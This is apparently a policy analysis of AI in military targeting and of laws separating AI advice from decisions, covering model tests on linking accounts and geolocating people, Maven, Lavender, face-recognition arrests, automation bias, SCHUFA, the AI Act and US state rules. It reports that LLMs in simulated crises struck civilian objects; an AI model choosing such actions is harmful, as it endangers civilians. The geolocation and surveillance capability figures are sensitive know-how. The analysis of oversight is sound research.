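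To test the "find" step, the researchers generated social media posts for two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. They built 200 tasks across simulated WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook accounts. A model had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person, then sort the people into those of interest, their close associates and those who were irrelevant. Its score combined the share of true matches it found with the share of its proposed matches that were correct. Claude Mythos Preview did best at both linking accounts and sorting people. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, linked accounts about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks, but fell behind when the evidence was noisier and the people were more careful.

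The speed is perhaps more striking than the scores. An analyst would need roughly two and a half hours just to read a median sample of about 37,000 words. Mythos Preview produced its complete assessment in about 11 minutes.

To test "fix", the researchers used real data with known locations. In one test, models had to work out where 6,000 Flickr photographs were taken, without a search tool or hidden location data. In another, they had to work out where each of 1,697 Twitter users in a 2010 dataset lived, using a week of that user's posts and a restricted search tool.

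| Model | Median error, photos | Photos placed within 1 km | Median error, home from posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

Top players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street images, have a median error of 151 km. The comparison is loose, because the players saw different pictures and could look around the scene, which should have helped them. In the text test, at least one model reliably placed 135 of the users within a kilometre of home. Most of them had named a street, a campus building or a venue. Another 17 revealed their location through clues such as dialect, bus lines and local sports teams, and the researchers attributed the remaining 23 mostly to luck.

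None of these results would be enough to aim a missile. A typical error of 37 km is too large for a strike, though small enough for an intelligence service to know which city to search. The invented posts were sometimes repetitive and unnatural, and the photographs and tweets came mainly from ordinary life rather than a battlefield. The search restrictions may also have limited the models' performance. Anthropic leaves locating a position in near real time in a sparsely populated war zone to future research.

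The same researchers also had models write software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle, which belongs to the "engage" step. Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured car in 80% of launches, but its hit rate across all nine settings was only 20%, and no model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys. The models compared much better with human experts on the steps that a policy would call analysis. If that pattern holds outside the tests, a rule that restricts only action would still allow the use of models in the part of targeting where they already help most.

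### Why Maven is not an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense draws its own line through the targeting cycle in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find, track and prioritise potential targets beforehand.

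A drone that searches an area for radars and dives onto whichever it finds is an autonomous weapon under this definition. Software that only recommends targets is not, because a person selects the target and someone or something else carries out the strike. This holds even if the person always selects the software's top recommendation. The definition depends on who makes the final selection and does not limit how far software may narrow the options beforehand.

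Even weapons that meet the definition are not banned. Senior officials must review whether the weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Brennan Center notes that broad human decisions about where and how to use a weapon may be enough to meet that standard.

The wording may change soon, or may have changed already. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security still described the update as pending in July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so anyone who copies the 2023 definition into a contract should first check that it still applies. A Senate committee also endorsed a draft law in June that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Arms Control Association's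 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That phrase already appears in the directive, so the draft would give it the force of law without making it much more precise.

*Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change, treating the whole AI-enabled chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. A reviewer could then no longer clear Maven just because an officer approves the strike.

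### Do company red lines miss the point?

AI companies have tended to set their firmest military limits where the directive does. In its 2026 contract dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic held out for restrictions on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, argue that such red lines set a very low bar. They think prohibitions on extreme cases earn companies a reputation for responsibility while drawing attention away from the decision-support systems those companies are already helping to build.

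Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made a related complaint in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They argued that the debate about dangerous uses of general-purpose models had focused on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected intelligence, surveillance and target identification, where militaries were already using AI.

Shoker and Dorsey's case rests largely on pace. The more targets a system produces, the less time people have to verify each one, and some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds per target. Shoker and Dorsey also object to how companies test their models. A score on a fixed set of questions is weak evidence of how an officer will use the model under pressure, with thousands of outputs to review, so they want states to test the model, interface, staff and tempo together before using the system.

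The usual reply is that a person still approves every strike, but at Minab that approval didn't catch an error that an analyst had written down seven years before. Pentagon policy requires people to select the targets, and after Minab, officials repeated that Maven neither selects nor removes targets independently. RUSI's researchers add that automation doesn't remove accountability, and that commanders and analysts must answer for mistakes. This establishes who is responsible for a mistake, but not whether human approval prevents one.

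Supporters of the technology also argue that better analysis can spare civilians, and Minab strengthens their case. A program that compared each target with public maps might have flagged the school. The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office have since made dozens of changes so that the system can flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones. Maven still can't correct the underlying database. The Pentagon has also reported that new tools, including a layer of civilian data for Maven, cut the time to validate such data by 97% in an army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified this, and that faster checks aren't necessarily better. The Pentagon centre behind the tools shrank from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025.

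Airwars counted nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war, which makes it hard to call the campaign precise in any ordinary sense. But the count can't show whether Maven increased or reduced civilian deaths, because there is no comparable campaign without AI. Maven could have made each strike safer and still led to more deaths by making many more strikes possible.

Shoker and Dorsey have the better case on the narrower question of where companies put their limits. Anyone who promises that better analysis will save civilians is assuming that analysis changes who lives and dies, which is a reason to write rules for it. A provider could leave translation and image labelling unrestricted and set conditions on any output that nominates a target, ranks it or pairs it with a weapon, whoever approves the strike afterwards. Such a rule would cover most of what Maven does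 at the "target" step, but it would not have caught the mistake at Minab, which entered the system as a plain description of a building.

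## Checking whether human review keeps advice separate from the decision

Anthropic lets a lender use Claude's recommendation if a qualified person reviews it, and the Pentagon defends Maven by saying that people select the targets. Both positions depend on what the reviewer does. Suppose a model recommends refusing 500 loans in a month and the loan officer signs all 500 refusals. The officer may have read every file and agreed, or may have signed without reading them, in which case the model made the decisions. An output counts as advice only if someone can reject it and sometimes does, so a rule that treats advice more leniently than decisions needs a way to tell these two cases apart.

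### What a real check needs

A reviewer needs at least five things:

- Time to examine the case itself as well as the model's output.
- Information that doesn't come from the model. An officer who sees only a score of 31 out of 100 has nothing to compare it with.
- Enough competence in the field to recognise a wrong answer.
- Authority to say no, and the knowledge that they have it.
- No penalty for refusing. If a bonus depends on cases closed per hour, every objection costs the reviewer money.

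*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar list and recommends training reviewers on cases where the tool is known to be wrong.

An organisation can record how many minutes its reviewers spend on each case and the share of outputs they reject, known as the override rate. This rate is hard to interpret without an estimate of how often the model errs. If the model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and reviewers reject two, at least eight mistakes got through. Even if reviewers reject ten, some of those may be cases the model got right. The most direct test is to plant some cases with known errors among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch.

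A Los Angeles court provides an example of what such records can reveal, although its reviewers were checking requests from debt collectors, not an AI. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied cases that the collector wins because the debtor never responds. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages. The court rejected none of the 92 requests in a random sample, though six had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether.

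The attorneys were qualified and the court had the power to refuse, so the most likely problem is a lack of time. Law students who had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, but no AI, rejected eight of the eleven cases with defects this serious. The checklist may have helped as much as the extra time.

### The arithmetic of a thousand targets

Outsiders can at least estimate how much time a reviewer could have had. One figure for the Iran campaign is 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At that rate, one reviewer working without a break would have 86 seconds for each target. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 167 hours, so finishing within the 24 hours would require seven reviewers working without a break.

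| Time per target | Total hours | People working 24 hours without pause | People on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 86 seconds | 24 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 minutes | 67 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 7 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 42 | 125 |

Twenty-one people is not many for a large military, so the pace alone doesn't prove that the review was superficial. The staffing is not public. Analysts may also have checked many of the sites months before the war, which would have given them more time for the review but also left more time for a building to change use, as at Minab. But if a single commander had to approve all 1,000 strikes, that commander had 86 seconds for each, however many analysts had worked on the list.

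Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon has also cut staff across its civilian-harm programmes, not only at its civilian-protection centre. These staff might have supplied independent information about civilians, but they didn't necessarily check individual targets, so we can't infer from the cuts how long anyone spent on a strike. Shoker and Dorsey also report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers and has called safety and legal practices "operational risks". A lawyer who has heard this may well expect to be penalised for objecting.

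### Lavender

The best-known allegation of superficial review concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham reported on it for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, relying on unnamed intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 potential targets. Fortune could not verify the account.

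In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer said that people often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing. They did this despite knowing that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. According to Ynetnews, the intelligence unit found that error rate by checking a random sample before the army approved wide use of the system.

If the rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking every name on the list for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours. Checking each for ten minutes would take about 6,200 hours, or 26 people working eight hours a day for a month. The military could probably have found 26 people, so if the officers' account is right, it kept the checks short more by choice than by necessity.

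More time alone would not have been enough, though. The officers reportedly used their 20 seconds to confirm that the target was male. That check would catch a woman listed by mistake, but the reported errors included people with only a loose connection to militant groups. Many of them were presumably men, so spending longer confirming their sex would not have revealed the mistake.

The Israel Defense Forces rejected this description in a reply to The Guardian, saying it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and information systems in general as "merely tools for analysts", who must examine each target independently. That account puts Lavender in the analytical tier. Both accounts could be accurate, because the reply mostly describes what the rules require, while Abraham's sources describe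 what officers did.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider the claim about seconds-long checks probably incorrect, citing later reporting by The Washington Post. They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. Even on that account, a commander who sets a confidence level is deciding about a list, like the manager who rejects every applicant outside the top 50 before seeing any names, and someone still has to examine the individuals. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the systems. Figures for how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they removed would settle much of the dispute.

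### When a face match is only a lead

Many American police departments have rules that separate analysis from action when officers use face recognition. The software compares a picture of a suspect with a database and returns similar faces. Under these rules, a match is an investigative lead, which justifies looking further but not making an arrest. The St. Louis policy calls the results "nonscientific" and warns officers not to use them as the sole basis for any decision.

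The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined whether officers follow such rules. Among 23 departments with detailed enough records, 15 had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. Some of those people were probably guilty, but officers still hadn't checked the match before arresting them. The 23 departments may not be typical.

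Officers often believed they had checked the software's results. In St. Louis, a detective ran a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask through the software, which returned several names, including Christopher Gatlin's. Police then put Gatlin's photo in a lineup for the victim, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. The victim first pointed to another man and settled on Gatlin after an officer prompted him. It took Gatlin more than two years to clear his name.

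A lineup doesn't provide evidence independent of the software's match. The software selects people who resemble the attacker, so a witness is likely to choose the same person for the same reason. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union, count fourteen publicly known wrongful arrests after false matches, at least seven of which involved lineups tainted in this way.

The warning attached to a match can also get lost when people pass the match on. Yu and Wessler describe a case in which a bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition software had identified Kimberlee Williams as a fraud suspect. The investigator told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her. Detectives there may not have known that the lead came from software. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

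Some newer rules specify what a check must contain. Under a settlement with another wrongly arrested man, Detroit police may no longer seek a warrant based only on a match and a lineup. Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026) forbids police even to hold the lineup unless they have other evidence. Such rules are easier to enforce than an instruction to treat a match with care, because a supervisor can check the file for other evidence without judging how carefully the officer considered the match.

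If wrongful-arrest suits succeed, they may also give officers a reason to check a face recognition match before acting on it. The Post found four uncorroborated arrests in Florence, Kentucky, where the local prosecutor defended officers' use of "common sense". In November 2026 a federal judge let a suit against a Florence detective proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and denied the detective immunity at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing. McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026) describes a similar suit by a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail after a match by police in Fargo, North Dakota.

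### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, can be severe even among experts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On those 12, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. Experience helped, but very experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

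Kahn and colleagues found much less deference among future army officers. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had either ten or seven seconds to look. They then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education, taken from Horowitz and Kahn's (2024) earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

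On the easier images, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the public. Those rates include many trials in which the advice was correct. Counting only trials with wrong advice, the estimates are about 8% and 18%. Training may explain the difference, though the cadets also started out better at the task.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrust algorithms more often than they over-trust them. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to cover every easy trial with AI advice, including those where people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The study provides stronger evidence that trained people can resist bad advice than that they ignore good advice.

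People can be more likely to accept bad advice when evidence seems to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones. In the small number of cases where the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when one did.

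It is unclear how well these results apply to real work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks. A cadet taking part for a few bonus points has little reason to fear a superior's displeasure, and a physician in a study is not under pressure from waiting patients.

The number of errors that get past a human reviewer also depends on how many the model makes. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choose military actions in 90 simulated crises. All three targeted civilian objects, which the laws of war prohibit, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. The average number of civilian strikes per simulation was 0.90 for Gemini and 3.47 for Llama. The average score for simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in the crisis,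 when a human reviewer would probably be most tired.

These are older models with no military tuning, so their rates are weak evidence about Maven. But at those rates, a reviewer who stopped two out of three of Llama's civilian strikes would still let through more than one per simulation. Replacing Llama with Gemini would have prevented slightly more of these strikes than that reviewer would.

### Reviews that caught mistakes

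The Los Angeles study is also some of the best evidence that review of AI advice can work. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and quotes the relevant lines from the case file. Sixty-six law students reviewed cases with or without it. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about a quarter faster, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes.

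Citations helped here but misled some of the dermatologists, perhaps because the questions were different. Reading a quoted line is enough to check whether it contains the date of a debtor's last payment, but an accurate passage from a medical textbook may still not fit the patient. Review seems to work best when checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

Experts can also do well on harder judgements. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting its error. Unlike an officer looking at a name and a score, the pathologists had slides to examine for themselves.

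A designer can also withhold the model's verdict from reviewers. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that showing people only the evidence an AI had gathered raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was correct, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong. Displays that included the verdict raised accuracy more when it was correct but lowered accuracy when it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found less sign of over-reliance when people answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answer.

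A policy writer could use these results to define "meaningful review" more specifically. The policy could require customers who want an output treated as advice to give reviewers the underlying evidence, record review times and overrides, and test reviewers with planted errors. These requirements would burden a small firm with 200 job applications but would be reasonable for a bank or a police force. They work less well for armies, whose records are usually secret. For lethal force, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes stricter oversight of any system whose AI helps to choose or advise on targets with some autonomy, whether or not a person reviews its output. This rule is safer when nobody outside the military can check what the reviewer did.

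## When the law counts a score or recommendation as a decision

Many legal duties apply only to decisions, so a company that supplies scores has reason to say it makes no decisions, and the company that buys them has reason to say its own staff decide. Courts and legislators have addressed both claims in credit, hiring and public benefits, using different tests. Some tests depend on the kind of output the software produces, and others on how much weight people give that output or how well they check it.

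### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells businesses a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the judgment as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only sent information to its business partners and that they made the actual decisions.

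The EU's Court of Justice, the CJEU, did not accept this defence. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerns Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court took its three conditions in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
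2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, so the court treated this condition as met.
3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that banks draw "strongly" on the score, and that a low one leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

The court concluded that calculating a score is already an automated decision if the score "plays a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. By this reasoning, the agency's score would still count as a decision even if a bank employee signed every refusal.

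The court wanted to close a gap in protection. Under the GDPR, a person facing an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, and the bank might owe it but generally wouldn't have it. The court also saw a risk that companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them, much as an employer might have a model score applicants and a mail program reject them.

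Under the ruling, a credit score that counts as an automated decision is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. The safeguards include a right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. The German court seriously doubted that German law gave this authorisation, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

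As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the bank's behaviour. SCHUFA could therefore run the same calculation for two banks and be making a decision for only one of them, depending on how closely each follows the score. This is awkward for an agency that doesn't know how its customers use its scores.

In February 2025, the CJEU addressed the secrecy that OQ had run into. In a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

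### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work

The EU's AI Act doesn't ask how often a user follows the output. It lists sensitive uses, among them recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness, and normally treats AI systems intended for those uses as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm because it does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data.
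- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing a person's assessment.
- It prepares material for an assessment.

This exemption is one of the closest things to a general allowance for analysis in the laws compared here, but it isn't available to systems that profile people, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal matters such as someone's reliability, health or performance at work. SCHUFA's scoring is profiling, so a similar credit score couldn't qualify even if banks gave it little weight.

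In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which cover how to apply the exemption. One example, according to Enzai's *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification*, is a tool that sorts job applications into predefined categories. The tool may be exempt if it only sorts, but the draft treats it differently if it scores or ranks the candidates.

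Human review doesn't exempt a system either. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the draft's position that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it can't change what the system is for. Splitting a process into parts doesn't help much. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft as denying the exemption to any part of a larger AI system if the system's combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.

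Freshfields notes that the company supplying the system makes this assessment itself. That company may have built a hiring product on somebody else's model. The supplier must document its reasoning and enter the system in a public database, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026). Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems* warns suppliers not to rely on disclaimers or narrow descriptions of a system's purpose.

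None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Four American tests

M-25-21, a 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires US federal agencies to apply extra risk controls to "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. The output need not be the only principal basis, so AI can qualify even if a caseworker has another principal basis for refusing a benefit. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) kept this definition. It let agencies cover much ordinary commercial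 software with a general certification but required them to report every high-impact use individually.

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test its software for race and gender bias every year, publish the report and notify applicants. These duties apply only if the software serves to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, that is the case if the employer does one of the following with a score, ranking or similar output:

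- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, notes that two employers could use the same model and have different legal duties, because each employer decides how much influence the model has.

Colorado's 2024 act covered AI that was "a substantial factor" in a consequential decision, according to Krieg DeVault, but the state replaced that test before applying it. In May 2026 the governor signed the new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

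Colorado's new law applies when an output "materially influences" a decision in areas such as lending, employment, housing and public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people or by constraining the choice. The law exempts tools used solely to summarise, translate or organise information for human review. A separate exemption for summarising does not apply if the system also produces a score, prediction or other inference that materially influences the decision. The law therefore draws a version of the line between analysis and action, but it puts influential predictions on the restricted side.

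In Colorado, an acceptable use policy can also affect whether the law covers a chatbot. A chatbot that gives consumers information or recommendations falls outside the law if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in them. Anthropic and OpenAI allow many such uses with human review, so their policies, read literally, probably wouldn't meet the second condition. The law therefore gives providers a reason to write a stricter ban than they might otherwise want.

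California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. In *A view from DC* (2026), Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, writes that they cover only software that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, complained that Colorado's threshold is significantly lower. From January 2027, a company that uses the same score in the same way in both states could owe a notice to a loan applicant in Denver but not to one in Los Angeles.

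### What happened when employers classified themselves

Under Local Law 144, each employer decides whether its own software is covered. In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* reports that 18 employers had a public audit report and 13 had a notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice.

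These figures don't prove that most employers broke the law. Some may have used no such software, known nothing about the law, or still been waiting for an auditor. Others may have concluded that their software wasn't covered, held back an audit they had paid for, notified applicants by email, or posted the documents where the students couldn't find them. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, which is what the researchers mean by "null compliance". Their sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may differ for warehouses and restaurants.

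There is some evidence that the result is due in good part to employers deciding for themselves whether the law covers them. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Several posted statements that they didn't rely solely on such tools, which isn't enough to exempt them from the law.

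Employers also had a reason to keep audits private. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but an audit showing that a tool favours one group could support a much more expensive discrimination case. In a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit of covered software and then declined to publish it. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) knew of only 44 public audit reports.

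The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's team found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. In the audit, the Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", as reported in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller also said, in a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI.

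Some of the 17 may be innocent, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate. But two public bodies examined the same companies, and one counted 1 while the other counted 17, so the employers' own classifications can't have been easy to check. The AI Act also relies on self-classification. Its public database should give authorities a list of suppliers that claimed the exemption, whereas New York has no such list.

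### One lender under each test

Suppose a lender buys scores from an outside agency and receives 1,000 loan applications. The scores favour 600 applicants and count against 400. A loan officer sees each score alongside the application and makes the final decision, which agrees with the score in 950 cases, or 95%.

In the SCHUFA ruling, the court relied on how often a low score led to a refusal, so that rate is more relevant here than the overall 95% agreement. If all 50 disagreements were approvals of low scorers, the lender refused 350 of the 400 low scorers, or 87.5%, and it is debatable whether that is "almost all". If all 50 were refusals of high scorers, the lender refused every low scorer, and the score looks much more like a decision.

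Colorado's answer depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January. Jordan Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, describes an interim draft from October in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). The draft presumes material influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. This presumption would cover all 950 cases, but the lender could rebut it with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information.

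Crenshaw fairly objects that the presumption treats correlation as causation, since a careful officer and an accurate model will often agree. If the officer would have matched the score in 930 cases without seeing it, then seeing it changed only about 20 decisions on balance. The lender could measure this by hiding the score in a random sample of applications. But only the lender can run this test, which is a decent argument for giving it the burden of proof.

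In California, the lender could follow the score in every case and still fall outside the rules if the officer analysed each application and had the power to decide differently. If the officer only clicked "approve" or "refuse" as the score suggested, the rules would apply even if the officer overrode a few scores.

OMB's memo and Local Law 144 don't cover private lending, but their wording can still be applied to it. Under the memo's wording, a federal loan programme with this record would struggle to deny that the score was a principal basis for its refusals. The lender could avoid New York's wording more easily, by giving the score, income, debts and employment history equal weight. No criterion would then outweigh the others, but the score might still match the outcome 95% of the time because the four tend to be correlated.

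| Test | Does it cover this lender's score? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Probably, depending on how many low scorers the lender refuses | In force |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Yes, because scoring a person's creditworthiness is profiling | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| OMB, "principal basis" | Probably, if the lender were a federal agency | Issued in 2025 for federal agencies |
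| Local Law 144 | Only if the score outweighs every other criterion, overrules them or stands alone | In force, for hiring and promotion |
| Colorado | Probably, unless the lender can show independent review | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California | Only if the officer's involvement is inadequate | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

### What a private policy could borrow

The AI Act's rule on profiling would probably be the easiest to copy. It depends on what the software produces, so a provider can often apply it from the request alone. A customer who asks a model to rate a named applicant's reliability is profiling that person, whatever a loan officer does with the answer. Anthropic's policy already treats credit scores in much the same way, and a profiling rule would extend that treatment to scores in every sensitive area.

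Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" would also improve on policies that use the phrase without explaining it. The reviewer must have training, primary evidence and the authority to override the system's output, and must not default to that output. A policy could also adopt Colorado's presumption and treat a score as influential unless the customer keeps records that show otherwise. SCHUFA suggests that customers who resell scores should have to give buyers enough information to explain a refusal to the person refused.

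A provider would find it much harder than a court to apply a test based on reliance. The CJEU could accept a German court's finding about how banks behave. But a provider could know that a customer's model gave 400 people low scores without knowing that 350 of them were then refused loans, or whether a score counted for 25% or 60% of the final decision. A large bank might agree by contract to share those records, but the provider would have to trust what most other customers told it, as New York mostly did with employers.

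## Restricting by end use and end user: export controls

Export officials have much the same problem as AI providers. The seller of a machine tool rarely sees what the buyer makes with it, and by the time anyone finds out, the tool is abroad. Governments therefore ask before the sale what the buyer wants the item for and who will end up using it. AI providers could base their acceptable use policies on the same questions, whatever kind of task the model performs.

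### How the US rules classify a sale

The Export Administration Regulations cover American goods, software and technology with civilian as well as military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers them. Whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on four things:

- The item. The Commerce Control List describes controlled items by their technical features. An item that the regulations cover but the list doesn't specify is called EAR99.
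- The end use, meaning what the item is for.
- The end user, meaning who will use it.
- What the exporter knows about the end use and the end user.

None of these depends on whether the item analyses or acts. An ordinary office program could need a licence because of who is buying it.

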